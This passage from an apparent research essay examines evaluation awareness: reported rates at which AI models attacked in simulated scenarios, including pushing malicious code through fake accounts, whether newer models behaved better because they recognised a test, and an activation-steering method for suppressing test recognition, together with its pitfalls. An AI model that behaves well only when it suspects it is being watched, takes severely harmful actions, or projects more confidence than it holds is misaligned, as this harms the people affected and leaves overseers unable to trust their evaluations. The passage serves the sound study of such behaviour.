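Mistakes in both directions make the most encouraging result since the UK incident hard to interpret. In UK AISI's simulated scenarios, the rate of attack fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for newer Claude models. The institute and Anthropic published their analyses on the same day in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they agreed on the improvement but not on its cause. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

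The evidence that models recognised the test comes from their reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Claude models did so much more often. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified an alignment test 45% of the time, also much less often than the newer models. The investigators concluded that they could not confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment.

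Suspicion of being tested could explain the whole fall in the attack rate from 60% to 1%, but it would have to be very common or occur almost only when Opus 5 would otherwise attack. This rough estimate assumes that Opus 5 would attack as often as Mythos 5 when it suspected nothing, and never when it suspected a test. If suspicion were equally likely in every run, Opus 5 would have to be suspicious in about 98% of them. But a model may become suspicious precisely when it considers an attack. If suspicion occurred only in runs that would otherwise have ended in one, it would need to occur in just 59% of all runs.

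Anthropic has some independent evidence for the effect of training. Biased reasoning has generally declined from one released model to the next, and more alignment training reduced it on a separate test. But Anthropic's imitation of the PyPI incident gave less reassuring results than UK AISI's scenarios. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

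Suspicion seems to have had opposite effects in the two experiments. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish between a model that recognises a simulation and one that recognises a test of its alignment. A model that recognises a simulation may behave worse than it would in reality, because it expects no one to get hurt, while one that recognises a test may behave better. Both can happen in a single run, and nobody knows how far the effects cancel out. Training probably accounts for some of the improvement, but neither 1% nor 30% is a good estimate of what Opus 5 would do on the real internet.

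People outside the company are in a weaker position to judge. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. METR reviewed that part of the report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked from the report alone. Reviewers with only the report can find weaknesses in its argument, but they cannot measure how often the model recognises a test.

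### Looking for recognition inside the model

An overseer who holds the weights can look for signs that the model has recognised a test without saying so in writing. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with tools for interpreting activations examines each transcript, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activations connect recognition of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

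Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how recognition changed the model's behaviour. Recognition might have affected whether the model deleted a company's records or how it worded a polite refusal, and it might have made the choice better or worse. The tools Anthropic used are also imperfect. One describes activations in ordinary prose but can make things up, and another gives only scores for single words. In the PyPI incident, the tools gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less certain internally than its confident statements implied.

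To measure the effect, the overseer can suppress the signs of recognition and run the test again. A common way to do this is to average the model's activations over many obvious tests, subtract the average over ordinary conversations, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction $v$. While the model runs, the software removes that direction from its activations $h$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

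If the model behaves worse with $h'$ than with $h$, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. When Anthropic tried suppression on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some misaligned behaviour became more common.

However, the altered model follows a different policy. The direction $v$ may represent more than recognition of a test, because obvious tests also differ from ordinary conversations in other ways, such as containing more temptations and more danger. Removing it could make the model less cautious in general, and the overseer would mistake this damage for the model's real tendencies. The altered model also still reads a context full of clues that it is being tested, while the software keeps it from drawing that conclusion. This state may never arise in real use. If recognition is spread over several directions, the model may still recognise the test after one is removed.

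The overseer can check for some of these problems. They can remove random directions of the same size, which should have less effect than removing $v$ if $v$ is special. They can also suppress $v$ during replays of ordinary conversations, where the model rarely suspects a test. If its behaviour there changes more than slightly, the suppression is doing something besides hiding the test. But suppressing $v$ can leave the model's responses to requests for recipes and bug fixes almost unchanged and still distort its response when someone offers it a bank's reserves. The overseer can't check for that distortion by comparison, because no one has a record of the unaltered model facing the real offer.
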